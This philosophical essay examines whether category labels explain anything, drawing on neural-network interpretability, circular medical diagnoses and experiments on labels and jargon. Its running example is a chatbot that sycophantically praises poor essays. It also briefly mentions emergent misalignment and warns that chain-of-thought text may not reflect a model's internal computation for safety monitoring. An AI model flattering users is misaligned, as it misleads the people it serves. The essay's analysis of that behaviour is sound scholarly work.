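Suppose that a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is the number of requests for approval and x₂ is the number of mistakes in the essay, and replaces negative results with zero. If the essay has 4 mistakes, a fourth request raises the result from 2 to 4. If it has 8 mistakes, the fourth request changes nothing, because the result is zero either way. A request for approval therefore has no fixed effect on the result, and its effect is much harder to work out in a network with many layers of such neurons.

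The deduction still works, because it needs only arithmetic. Páez's point rules it out as an explanation only if an explanation must show what each feature of the input contributed. The teacher could reasonably want this, since she may suspect that the student's pleading caused the praise. But Hempel and Oppenheim's four requirements do not include it.

### Whether the weights are a law

Páez's remaining objection is the strongest. Hempel held that a law cannot be equivalent to a finite list of particular facts, and a description of a trained network seems to be such a list: one weight is 2, another is −0.5, and so on. Páez concludes that a trained model contains nothing general.

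This goes too far, because the weights, though particular facts, imply something about every possible input when combined with the rules for computing with them. "This network praises an essay exactly when 4x₁ is greater than x₂ + 2" covers more than the verdicts the network has already given. It implies that the same student would have received criticism if the essay had contained 12 mistakes, since 12 is not greater than 14. The statement about the bald school board has no such implications for cases that did not occur. Páez himself remarks earlier in his chapter that a model allows infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs, and is in that respect more like a law of nature than a particular fact.

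But the statement covers only one network, though it covers every input to it, and it may stop being true of that network after more training. We could remove the reference to a particular network by writing "any network with exactly these weights", but for a large network this is little better than Hempel's generalisation about anyone exactly like Hitler, because only the network and its copies fit the description. Páez adds that a model is custom-made for one purpose and that the features it uses often correspond to nothing outside its data, though he thinks the features used by AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are probably an exception.

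Moving the weights back among the conditions does not help much. L₁ and L₂ are then the laws, and they are general because they hold for every network of this type. But they hold equally if the inputs describe a mammogram, so they contain nothing about essays or praise. Neither version of the argument contains the law the teacher was missing, which would be about sycophantic chatbots and would apply to this chatbot because of the kind of thing it is.

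The network's track record doesn't easily provide a covering law either. Páez considers the statistical law that a reliable cat detector will very probably recognise a picture of a cat. He objects that this adds nothing to calling the detector reliable. Erasmus and his co-authors propose to explain a network's accuracy by citing details of its training as statistical laws, but they do not state any such law.

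Even if the deduction from weights succeeds, it explains only single outputs. Páez notes that someone who asks about the model as a whole is asking for something more like the explanation of a law, for which Hempel and Oppenheim had no account. The teacher who asks why the chatbot habitually praises poor work is asking this kind of question. We could deduce from the weights the probability of praise for each poor essay and still not know what the essays have in common that leads to praise.

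### Many premises, few conclusions

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts that the argument about the mammogram network is a covering-law explanation. He objects to it using a rival theory, on which we explain things by deriving many kinds of phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws do this for planets, tides and projectiles. The argument about the mammogram network, by contrast, needs a huge number of premises and yields conclusions only about breast tissue. Prasetya rejects as gerrymandering any attempt to combine the premises into one by joining them with "and". He allows that the verdict would change if someone found a smaller set of principles from which to derive the weights.

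Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that an argument that unifies little is still an explanation, though an unimpressive one. They think unification is a standard for whole theories, and they find some unification in AI research. For example, gradient descent, which adjusts weights during training, is useful for analysing many different networks. The design of the mammogram network also works for sorting photographs into about a thousand categories.

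Someone who thinks an argument is explanatory because it unifies will not accept the claim about unimpressive explanations. The examples of unification are better, but none of them is a list of weights. Many networks share a training procedure or a design, whereas the weights distinguish one trained copy of a design from another. Erasmus and Brunet also concede that adding a network's weights to our premises may let us explain only that network's outputs.

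### A statement shorter than the weights

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the full record of a network's calculation for one input the "straightforward explanation", and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for that input. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they grant that the explanation is accurate and testable, but object that it is no shorter than the weights and provides no general laws.

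Such a proof exists for every output of every network, including those that nobody understands. So people who ask for an explanation of the chatbot's praise must want more than a deduction. They need a general statement that is much shorter than the weights but still lets them predict what the network will do.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect that such statements exist. A network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities allow a shorter description. We can record the motion of an idealised pendulum, for example, with an equation and a starting position instead of a long table. They infer that such a network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. A faithful explanation must match the network's activations at each layer as well as its final outputs. They also expect that an explanation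 people can understand will grow more slowly than the number of weights and will not grow with the number of inputs.

This argument makes it likely that there is some regularity to find, but not that people can find or understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. They conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in such networks, but offer no argument for it. They also point out that compressing a file into a zip archive makes it shorter without obviously making it easier to understand, so shortness is not enough for understanding.

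Some evidence comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and were trained on simple tasks. One network with ten weights was trained to pick out the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts.

ARC's explanation begins with the signs of the weights and whether four of them are larger than 1 in absolute value. These facts imply that the difference between the network's two outputs always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the inputs fall into. In four regions, ARC only had to check whether a₀ or a₁ is larger. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,000. The network can therefore go wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal, and the error rate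 ARC calculated from this is very close to the measured one.

ARC counts these checks as about 40 bits of information, whereas ten weights in the common 32-bit format take up 320. The explanation also applies to any other network of this design that passes the same checks, since it will succeed for the same reason. ARC used the analysis to write by hand a network that never makes a mistake, with every weight equal to 1 or −1.

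The same method does not work for larger networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the calculation, so an explanation that went through them one by one would soon be far longer than the weights. ARC more or less fully explained a network with 32 weights by exploiting approximate symmetries. The next network its researchers studied closely has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons compute. One, for example, tracks the largest of the numbers before the most recent one. But they could not turn this into a good estimate of how often the network is right, although anyone can download the 432 weights and deduce any output from them.

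The statement that the chatbot is sycophantic is shorter than the chatbot's weights, but nobody has derived the statement from the weights. What it implies about the next essay also depends on how the teacher defines "sycophantic".

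## Checking that the category is not defined by the thing it is meant to explain

If by "sycophantic" the teacher means only that the chatbot habitually praises poor work, she cannot use the word to explain that habit. A short procedure catches explanations of this kind:

1. Write down the explanandum.
2. Write down the criterion for the category, meaning what a thing must be like to belong to it.
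3. Put the criterion in place of the label, and see whether the explanation still adds anything to the explanandum.

We can replace the label with its definition in two diagnoses that Kajanoja and Valtonen (2024) contrast in *A Descriptive Diagnosis or a Causal Explanation?* "Her head hurts because she has a headache" becomes "her head hurts because her head hurts". "She coughs because she has a lung tumour" becomes "she coughs because there is an abnormal growth in her lung". The second claim may be false, but it is informative, because a person can have a lung tumour without coughing, or cough without having one.

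The criterion that defines a category is different from the evidence that something belongs to it. The dark lines in a star's spectrum may be our only evidence that its atmosphere contains hydrogen, but hydrogen is defined as the element whose atoms have one proton. Explaining the lines by the presence of hydrogen is therefore not circular.

If the substitution leaves only the phenomenon to be explained, the explanation is an empty restatement. If it also leaves the claim that the phenomenon has some unidentified cause, perhaps in a certain place, the label is a placeholder for that cause. If the criterion describes something that could be present without the phenomenon, or absent when the phenomenon occurs, the category has an independent criterion. Writing out the substitution helps because a restatement is easy to miss. Giffin and colleagues found that merely adding a name makes an explanation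 more satisfying.

### Opium and its dormitive virtue

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a medical candidate says that opium makes people sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The doctors examining him applaud and admit him. "Dormitive" means sleep-inducing and a "virtue" is a power, so replacing the terms with their definitions gives "opium makes people sleep because it has the power to make people sleep".

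In *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, Taylor collects similar complaints from philosophers of the period. Joseph Glanvill called the claim that fire burns because of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question". John Locke thought that a "faculty" of digestion is no more than something that is able to digest. Nicolas Malebranche worried instead that people who reason this way will give fire a separate power for each of its effects, one each for drying, hardening and softening things.

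The candidate's appeal to a dormitive virtue would work better as an answer to a different question, such as why a particular person fell asleep. In one of Taylor's examples, Laura fell asleep because she took opium, which has a dormitive virtue. If we replace "has a dormitive virtue" with its definition, this becomes "Laura fell asleep because she took opium, which makes people sleep". That is informative, because she might instead have fallen asleep because she had been up all night. It also helps to explain why she fell asleep faster than Sarah, who took no opium.

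Even the candidate's answer has defenders, who argue that its abstract noun can stand for something in the opium that produces sleep, and not just for the fact that sleep follows. The philosopher C. S. Peirce writes, in a passage reproduced in *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009), that the joke works because everyone thinks the answer merely replaces a description of what opium does with an abstract noun. He adds that he used to think so too.

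Suppose we know only that people who take opium usually fall asleep soon afterwards. They might take it mostly at bedtime, or fall asleep because their doctor told them they would. Someone who credits the opium with a dormitive virtue rejects both of these explanations. As Taylor points out, this answer locates the cause in the opium rather than in the sleepers or their surroundings. It also implies that the cause is stable, so that opium from the same jar should work on other people next week, and that a chemist could look for it by separating the opium into its components and testing each one. A doctor could test whether the cause is in the opium by giving it at noon to well-rested people who don't know what they are taking. If they stayed awake, that would count against the dormitive virtue, whereas no experiment could refute a mere restatement of the fact that people usually fall asleep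 after taking opium.

This defence works best if the thing to be explained is only a correlation. Molière's doctors asked why opium *makes* people sleep, so they already took opium to be the cause. The candidate told them at most that some lasting property of opium is responsible, which they had probably assumed.

He also gives no clue to what the property is, how it acts, or whether opium has one such property or several. Taylor describes a dilemma in which the explanation is circular if the virtue is just the pattern of people falling asleep, and mysterious if it is something further, because nobody knows anything about it except its effect.

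Some philosophers hold that the most basic properties of matter are powers, and that these explain the regularities we observe. Alexander Bird, for example, says there is no ten-ton sphere of uranium because uranium is disposed to chain-react and explode before it reaches that weight. Taylor does not decide whether such explanations succeed, but she thinks the pattern must depend on a real power and the explanation must suit the occasion. An answer that is acceptable in a metaphysics seminar may be useless in a medical examination, where people usually want a mechanism.

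For opium, we now have an independent criterion. Taylor quotes the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick, who explains that opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble substances the body makes and bind to receptors in the brain. Chemists can detect morphine in a sample without putting anyone to sleep. The dormitive virtue was a placeholder, and those who located it in the opium were right, but they needed chemistry to find out what it was.

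### A disease name that became an explanation

"Syphilis" was once a placeholder too. *To what do psychiatric diagnoses refer?* (Maung, 2015) draws on the physician Ludwik Fleck for the term's history. Doctors at various times defined syphilis as a disease that responds to mercury, as a set of characteristic symptoms, and finally as infection with the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*. Under the definition by symptoms, "he has these sores because he has syphilis" either restated that he had the symptoms or referred to some unknown cause of the sores. Once doctors knew about the bacterium, they could instead say "he has these sores because *Treponema pallidum* has infected him".

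The new criterion applies to a different set of patients, since some infected people have no symptoms and a patient could have typical symptoms without the infection. If "syphilis" meant only the symptoms, earlier doctors were right to say that an uninfected patient with those symptoms had it, and the discovery gave the word a new meaning without teaching anyone more about what they had called syphilis.

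The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed a theory of reference that avoids this conclusion. In their theory, people attach a name to some sample cases, and the name then refers to the kind of thing those cases really are, even if nobody yet knows what that is. On this view, the earlier doctors were mistaken about the uninfected patient, and later doctors learned more about the same disease.

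For this to work, the sample cases must have something relevant in common. The neovitalists' "entelechy" was also a name for an unknown cause, and biologists never found anything that matched it. So the success of "syphilis" is no reason to expect researchers to find a single cause behind the next placeholder name.

### Sad because she has depression

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, defines major depression by its symptoms. A diagnosis requires at least two weeks of depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure in nearly all activities, together with other symptoms such as insomnia and loss of energy. "She is sad because she has depression" therefore means "she is sad because, for at least two weeks, she has been sad or has lost interest in nearly everything, and she has several other symptoms". We learn how long the problem has lasted and what accompanies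 it, but not what made her sad.

Kajanoja and Valtonen conclude that depression, defined this way, cannot cause depressed mood. They accept that it can cause someone to miss a social event, because missing events is not one of the criteria. They also accept that one symptom can cause another, as when insomnia leads to a loss of energy.

To find out how health organisations describe depression, they ran four Google searches, such as "What is depression?", and took the first 30 websites run by health organisations and universities in English-speaking Western countries. Governments ran 13 of them, non-governmental organisations nine, professional associations three, universities three and United Nations bodies two. They then sorted the descriptions into three groups:

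| Description of depression | Example | Websites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cause of its symptoms | "Depression causes feelings of sadness" | 16 |
| A label for a set of symptoms | "Depression describes a pattern of psychiatric symptoms" | 0 |
| Unspecified | "People with depression experience a low mood" | 14 |

The figure of 16 is less certain than it looks. The paper's methods section puts websites that used both causal and descriptive language in the unspecified group, but its results section counts them as causal. Only one of the two authors analysed the data, and the causal group included milder statements, such as that depression affects how people feel. The more informative result is that none of the 30 websites explicitly presented the diagnosis as a description of symptoms. Kajanoja and Valtonen did not study how readers understood the websites, and knew of no research that had directly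 tested whether such wording affects the public.

Other diagnoses in the same manual pass the check. Mind Hacks' *Why we need to get better at critiquing psychiatric diagnosis* (2017) notes that the manual bases the diagnosis of obstructive sleep apnoea on a laboratory recording of the patient's sleep. "He is exhausted because he has sleep apnoea" then means "he is exhausted because his breathing repeatedly stops while he sleeps", which is a real explanation if true. Maung's *The Causal Explanatory Functions of Medical Diagnoses* (2016) argues that a medical diagnosis explains symptoms by identifying their actual cause, but that the doctor must also understand how this cause produces them. That understanding comes from medical theory, not from the diagnosis.

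### Replies on behalf of the diagnosis

Ronald Pies and Mark Ruffalo replied to Kajanoja and Valtonen in *No, Psychiatric Diagnoses Do Not Reflect Circular Logic*, published in Psychiatric Times. They compare depression to the volcano that destroyed Pompeii. We can truthfully say that an eruption destroyed the city even if we don't know what causes eruptions, and they think we can likewise say that schizophrenia causes hallucinations even if we don't know what causes schizophrenia.

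The psychiatrist Awais Aftab, who shares many of their conclusions, rejects this analogy in *The Explanatory Value of Descriptive Diagnosis*. The destruction of a city is not part of an eruption, so an eruption destroying a city is like depression causing unemployment. But low mood is part of depression, just as flowing lava is part of an eruption.

The same objection defeats another of Pies and Ruffalo's arguments, that if depression can make someone miss an event, it has causal power, and so could in principle also make that person sleep badly. Depression could cause the missed event without causing the poor sleep that is part of it, just as a storm can sink a ship without causing the wind it consists of.

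Aftab's better reply is that the listed symptoms help doctors recognise depression but do not constitute it. Clinicians know of features of depression that are not on the list, and some network of causes must be producing the symptoms. If he is right, the diagnosis is a placeholder for those causes, and replacing "depression" with the list is like replacing "syphilis" with a description of sores. He also warns that casual talk of depression "causing" symptoms encourages people to imagine a separate entity inside the patient, such as a faulty process in the brain.

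Depression may have no single cause. Maung (2016), in *Diagnosis and causal explanation in psychiatry*, cites estimates that up to half of cases involve no disturbance of the main stress-hormone system, and that up to two thirds may not involve underactive serotonin signalling. He asks what the diagnosis could explain if its causes vary this much.

A diagnosis of depression can rule out some causes. The manual excludes symptoms clearly due to another medical condition, so the full criterion includes something like "and no thyroid disorder, tumour or drug accounts for this". A doctor can infer from the diagnosis that thyroid hormone will not help. But Maung admits that, by this standard, "not tuberculosis" would explain a cough. Doctors also sometimes diagnose depression in people with multiple sclerosis even though the sclerosis may be causing the low mood, and in those cases the diagnosis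 does not rule out the sclerosis as a cause.

A diagnosis can also narrow down the possible causes. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim denied that this is enough for an explanation. If a test shows that a patient's joint pain comes from either rheumatoid arthritis or lupus, he said, we have two possible explanations and don't know which is correct. Maung replies that both are autoimmune diseases affecting several parts of the body, and that knowing this suggests treatments and further tests. But doctors can list the diseases in that group, while nobody can list all the causes of depression, and Maung calls the present value of a depression diagnosis for narrowing down causes "modest at best".

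Maung's remaining suggestion is that the symptoms may cause one another. Tiredness may lead to poor concentration, then to worry and sleepless nights, which make the tiredness worse. If "depression" means such a network, the diagnosis explains why a patient's symptoms occur together and persist, though not what started them. Maung doubts that this account fits every diagnosis, because it is unclear how the hallucinations of schizophrenia would cause its blunted emotions. He concludes that a patient may be sad "because of" depression, in the sense that the diagnosis gives some causal information, but that it is a mistake to call depression the cause of her sadness.

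Defenders of psychiatric diagnosis also point to evidence other than symptoms. According to Psychiatric Times' *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists*, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze argued in 1970 that psychiatrists should test each diagnosis against several independent lines of evidence. Pies and Ruffalo mention family history, the course of the illness and the response to treatment. However, a later article, Psychiatric Times' *Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, concedes that the vast majority of diagnoses have no specific biological validators.

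Such evidence does not change the definition of depression, so the substitution gives the same sentence as before. But if depression runs in families and responds to particular treatments, the name is more likely to stand for real causes. "Fever of unknown origin", an example that Pies and Ruffalo take from Aftab, has no such support. A doctor who gives it as the cause of a patient's fever tells her only that the fever has a cause.

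### Programs named after abilities

A programmer can name part of a program after an ability it does not have. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics" and ridiculed AI researchers for using them. According to Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott admitted to the mistakes he was mocking. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* gives UNDERSTAND and GOAL as examples and describes his remedy. The researcher should replace the name with a meaningless one, such as G0034, and see whether she can still convince herself that the part does what the old name suggested.

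Suppose a programmer says that her program answered a question correctly because it ran UNDERSTAND. The code is UNDERSTAND only because she gave it that name, so replacing the name with its definition gives "the program answered correctly because it ran the code that I named UNDERSTAND". This isn't circular, and it may be true, since the program might fail if she deleted that code. But it contains nothing about understanding. To justify the name, she would have to show what the code does.

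In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues make a similar complaint about language models. Many recent models produce a long text before answering, and researchers call this text a "reasoning trace" or "chain of thought". DeepSeek trained one such model, R1, by automatically checking its final answers and making outputs with correct answers more likely. This does not guarantee that the steps before an answer are correct. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer the neutral term "derivational trace".

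If a "reasoning trace" is the text before the answer, then "R1 solved the problem because it reasoned first" means "R1 solved the problem because it produced text before its answer". That still explains something, because models trained to produce such text do better on many tasks. But it does not explain why the text helps, or show whether its steps lead logically to the answer.

R1's text sometimes contains the word "aha", which its developers presented as a sign of sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person's "aha" can mark a change of mental state, whereas R1 has no such state and its next step differs only in having one more word to work from. That conclusion is premature, because the activations that led to the "aha" might already have differed in some relevant way from those at earlier steps, which researchers could check. Kambhampati and colleagues also object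 to treating the text as a readable record of how the model reached its answer, though not to research into how the text helps the model. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) warns against relying on such text to monitor a model's safety until there is evidence that it corresponds to the model's internal computations.

### Flattering because it is sycophantic

With the teacher's explanation, everything depends on what she means by "sycophantic".

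| Criterion for "sycophantic" | Her explanation after the substitution | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It habitually flatters its users. | The chatbot flattered the student because it habitually flatters its users. | Empty restatement, if she is explaining the habit |
| Training gave it some lasting property that makes it flatter. | The chatbot flattered the student because training gave it some property that makes it flatter. | Placeholder |
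| It accepts its users' false claims about arithmetic. | The chatbot flattered the student because it accepts its users' false claims about arithmetic. | Independent criterion |

The placeholder locates the cause in the chatbot's weights. But the chatbot might have praised the essay because the student begged for praise, or because the company had put an instruction to be encouraging at the start of every conversation. An engineer could test this by submitting the same essay without either. If the praise disappeared, the placeholder would be wrong. If it remained, the engineer would have good reason to look for a cause in the weights, but would not yet know what it was.

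The teacher can classify the chatbot by whether it accepts wrong sums, without showing it any essays. Her explanation is then no longer circular, but it may be false, because a chatbot that accepts wrong sums could still criticise essays harshly. Checking for circularity does not show whether an explanation is true. This also applies to explanations that use other named behaviours, such as "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to misbehave much more widely.

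People do not always know which criterion they are using. The teacher may sincerely say that sycophancy involves much more than praising essays. We can test this by asking what would make her stop calling the chatbot sycophantic. Suppose it corrects every false sum, contradicts its users about history and tells them when their plans are foolish, and she still calls it sycophantic because it praises poor essays. Then praising poor essays is her real criterion, and when she explains the praise by calling the chatbot sycophantic, she is only repeating that it habitually praises poor essays.

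## Why a name feels like an explanation, and how to correct for it

The teacher may accept that "the chatbot is sycophantic" only restates that it habitually praises poor work, and still feel that the sentence explains something. Psychologists have studied this feeling by asking people how satisfying they find explanations that differ only in whether they contain a name.

### An invented disorder

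Giffin and colleagues made up the word "Depathapy" for this purpose. In one of their stories, a man called Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokes that he should have it. Some participants read that he did so because he has a tendency to imitate other people and obey their commands. Others read that he did so because he has Depathapy, which was defined as that same tendency. Nobody had heard of Depathapy, so the name added no information. Three other stories used the same name for different odd behaviour.

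They ran three experiments with 160 American adults in each. Every participant read one story and rated the explanation from 1 (not at all satisfying) to 7 (very satisfying). The experiments differed in how they introduced the tendency.

| Wording of the explanation | With the name | Without the name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He has a tendency to … | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| He has a condition that is defined by a tendency to … | 4.39 | 3.58 |
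| He has a condition that causes a tendency to … | 4.08 | 3.74 |

The name made a statistically significant difference with the first two wordings but not with "causes", whether or not the figure of 3.74 is correct. That figure is probably a misprint, because Giffin and colleagues also report that, without the name, "causes" was 0.41 standard deviations more satisfying than "is defined by". That difference is about three quarters of a point, which would put the figure near 4.3, slightly above the figure with the name.

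They conclude that people infer a hidden cause from a name, even when the name only restates what it is supposed to explain. Names stopped making explanations more satisfying once the explanations mentioned a cause anyway, as we would expect if this inference is what makes a name satisfying. In the first two experiments, participants who had seen the name also agreed more strongly that everyone with the tendency shares a common cause (4.21 against 3.73, then 4.38 against 3.90). These answers partly accounted for the difference in satisfaction.

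The name also changed what people thought of Randy. In the first experiment, people who had seen the name blamed him less for taking the painting (4.55 against 5.40). They were also more confident that other people with the tendency would behave as he did (5.31 against 4.29), though the name gave them no grounds for either difference.

Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in a paper also called *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the first experiment in Russian with 314 people. The name again made the explanation more satisfying, but it accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 7 per cent in the original. It did not affect whether participants believed in a common cause. This result fits poorly with the hidden-cause account but does not refute it, because participants were asked whether all and only people with the tendency share one cause. Someone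 could doubt that and still think that something in Randy made him take the painting.

Aslanov and his co-authors suggest that the name works by making people think of an illness. They asked another 133 students to recall a story a week after reading it. Of the 68 who had seen the name, only 5 remembered the word "depathapy", but 72 per cent described the behaviour as an illness, compared with 25 per cent of the other students. This is compatible with the hidden-cause account, since most people assume that illnesses have causes. It also suggests that a name might work differently for things nobody would take for an illness.

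### Names that other people use

The psychologists Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman argue that a name satisfies people partly because it suggests that somebody else knows more. They call a label "entrenched" if a community commonly uses it. In *Explaining without Information*, they report four experiments in which people preferred explanations with entrenched labels, even when the label only named the thing to be explained. In the last two experiments, most participants could not say that entrenchment had influenced them.

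In a later study, Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman's *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* (2020), participants considered a story in which a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about being infected by parasites. One replies, "Because he has perreptophobia." In one version, the colleagues had found that mental health experts accept this name. In the other, they had found no record of the condition and named it themselves. Both versions state that nothing else is known about perreptophobia. Participants nevertheless thought the reply answered the question better if experts already used the name.

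The experiments count against several other explanations of this preference:

- People may dislike a word that the listener does not know. But the preference remained when the listener was an expert familiar with the topic.
- People may confuse a good explanation with a word that is convenient in conversation. When the researchers asked about these separately, common use raised both ratings.
- Participants may not have believed that the label was uninformative. Their answers to other questions showed that they had accepted what the story told them.
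- Participants may have been careless. The preference did not depend on how attentive or reflective they were.

In another story, about a patient with an unusual fear of winds, some participants read that her symptoms occurred together by accident. They still found a label more explanatory when it was commonly used. According to the study's abstract, common use led people to believe in a cause they had just learned did not exist.

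It can also matter which community uses the label. Molnar and Sloman (2025), in *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, found that American Democrats and Republicans rated a circular explanation as more informative if either party used its label than if neither did. But they found it more persuasive if the label was common in their own party.

A community's use of a name does not fully explain the Depathapy results. Giffin and colleagues asked participants whether experts recognised Randy's tendency as a disorder, and the name made no significant difference to their answers. People may therefore infer a cause from a name without thinking about who uses it, and may find the name even more convincing if they know that experts use it.

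### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

Technical terms can have a similar effect without naming the thing to be explained. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One question was why scented candles cause bladder cancer. The circular answer was that burning the candles changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to bladder cancer. A second version added that the change was to "base excision repair", one of the ways cells mend damaged DNA. A third version replaced some of the plain words with the technical term.

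Cruz and Lombrozo did the same with partial explanations and with complete ones, which described each step from the candle to the cancer. The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 and how much jargon changed it.

| Explanation | Plain words | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Partial | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
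| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |

Added jargon helped only the circular explanations, since −0.02 and −0.08 are too small to distinguish from zero. Adding jargon did not make them easier to understand, and replacing plain words with jargon made them harder. Participants still rated a circular explanation with jargon at about 3.5, well below a complete one in plain words.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice a gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. They tested this by asking people to what extent each explanation had gaps. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and this accounted for more than half of the gain in satisfaction. Jargon also made the writer sound more like an expert, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because jargon did the same for complete explanations without making them more satisfying.

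In the candle example, "base excision repair" carries some information, because it tells an informed reader that the problem lies in how cells repair DNA. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore repeated the experiment with invented words. For instance, they scrambled "hydrolysis" into "dryholysis", and in mock social media posts they replaced "base excision repair" with "bensatonicity". These words still made circular explanations more satisfying, by about 0.3 points in the posts, and people's ratings of the gaps accounted for all of that increase. Readers could not have learned anything from "bensatonicity", so they must have assumed it meant something relevant.

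An explanation may not need technical terms to have this appeal. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) asked 255 people to choose between good and bad explanations. The participants generally chose well, except when only the bad explanation mentioned neuroscience. In another experiment, with 159 people, neuroscience jargon had no more effect than a simple reference to the brain. Saying that something was active "inside the model" might have the same effect, although these studies did not test that.

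### Because he is a dog

The names so far have been empty by design, but people also accept categorical explanations that use familiar names, such as "Fido has four legs because he is a dog". The psychologist Sandeep Prasada argues that they are right to. In his theory, our concept of a kind includes "principled connections" to some of its properties. We expect a dog to have four legs simply because it is a dog, and think something is missing if it has three. Many dogs wear collars, but we don't think a dog without one is lacking anything, and "Fido wears a collar because he is a dog" sounds wrong.

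Haward, Carey and Prasada (2021), in *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations*, distinguish properties true only of some members of a kind from those true of the kind in general, and hold that only some of the latter have a principled connection to the kind. A formal explanation, in Prasada's sense, identifies a property as having such a connection. He regards this as a legitimate way of explaining, alongside describing a mechanism or a purpose.

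His critics think such answers give very little information by themselves. Aslanov and Guerra (2024) report in *Tautological formal explanations are satisfactory regardless of prior knowledge* that the psychologist Susan Gelman and her colleagues think "because he is a dog" satisfies us by pointing to a cause inside dogs that we could investigate. Hemmatian and Sloman think it points to what other people know about dogs. On either view, the answer depends on information it does not contain.

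Aslanov and Guerra tested whether the form of an answer is enough to satisfy people. They used explanations that really are tautologies, such as the one about alcohol being a carcinogen, or that the archaeologist Heinrich Schliemann could speak at least 15 languages because he was a polyglot. They compared each tautology with an open restatement and a proper explanation by asking students in Chile and Russia, 48 in each country after exclusions, to rate them from 1 to 7.

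| Type of explanation | Chile | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open restatement | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Restatement using a category label | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Proper explanation | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Students who could pick the correct definition of a label rated the tautologies about as highly as students who could not. Aslanov and Guerra think this is a problem for Prasada, because a person who does not know what a polyglot is cannot know which properties are principled for polyglots. But the evidence is weak. They calculated that the experiment had only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting the effect of knowledge they were looking for. Also, a student who wrongly thought that a polyglot is a trained linguist might still expect polyglots to speak many languages.

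The results show that people will accept a tautology with the same form as "because he is a dog", so finding a formal explanation satisfying is poor evidence that it is informative. The results don't settle whether that answer is a good explanation. But even if Prasada is right about dogs, his theory does not explain how they come to have four legs. Similarly, learning that we expect praise from a sycophantic chatbot by default would not help the teacher much, since she wants to know why this chatbot gives it.

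Some circular answers may still help people look for a better one. *Circular but Suggestive* (Meyer and Keil, 2024) gives the example that vocal cords change pitch by modulating the frequency of vibrations in the air. This only restates a change of pitch in the language of physics, but it suggests looking for something in the throat that can make air vibrate faster or slower. On a 100-point scale, 260 people rated such answers about 12 points more insightful than circular answers in everyday words, and answers that described the mechanism about 20 points more insightful.

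In a second study with 89 people, those who found an answer insightful also tended to say that it would help them search for information (a correlation of 0.42) and that it narrowed down the possible mechanisms (0.50). Meyer and Keil did not test whether these answers helped anyone search. They also point out that such answers can mislead. A refrigerator cools air by slowing the air's particles, but someone who wants to know how refrigerators work would waste time studying individual particles.

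### Corrections that psychologists have tested

Cruz and Lombrozo tested two ways of making people less impressed by jargon. In one experiment, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and then rated it again. In the candle example, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. The answer was in the complete explanation but not in the circular one.

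Before the question, people who read circular explanations rated those with jargon about 0.95 points higher than those without. Afterwards the difference was about 0.55 points, a reduction of 0.41. Roughly half of the reduction came from lower ratings of explanations with jargon, and the rest from higher ratings of those without. For complete explanations, jargon's effect on satisfaction did not change significantly.

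In the other experiment, 512 people read circular explanations and then wrote their own explanations of the same phenomena. Writing reduced jargon's advantage in satisfaction by 0.55 points, from about 1.1. Satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose by 0.13. When the explanation they had read contained jargon, participants also became less confident, again by 0.42 points, that other people would think well of their own. Most had been unable to reproduce the jargon. In a subsample of 374 people, only 22 per cent of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any.

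Both exercises therefore removed about half of the effect. The analyst could try them on his claim that the chatbot praised the essay because its "flattery" latent was active. He could ask what the latent changes in later layers to make the word "brilliant" more probable, then try to write out the answer. If he can only write that the latent represents flattery, he will have learned that he doesn't know the mechanism, which the label had kept him from noticing.

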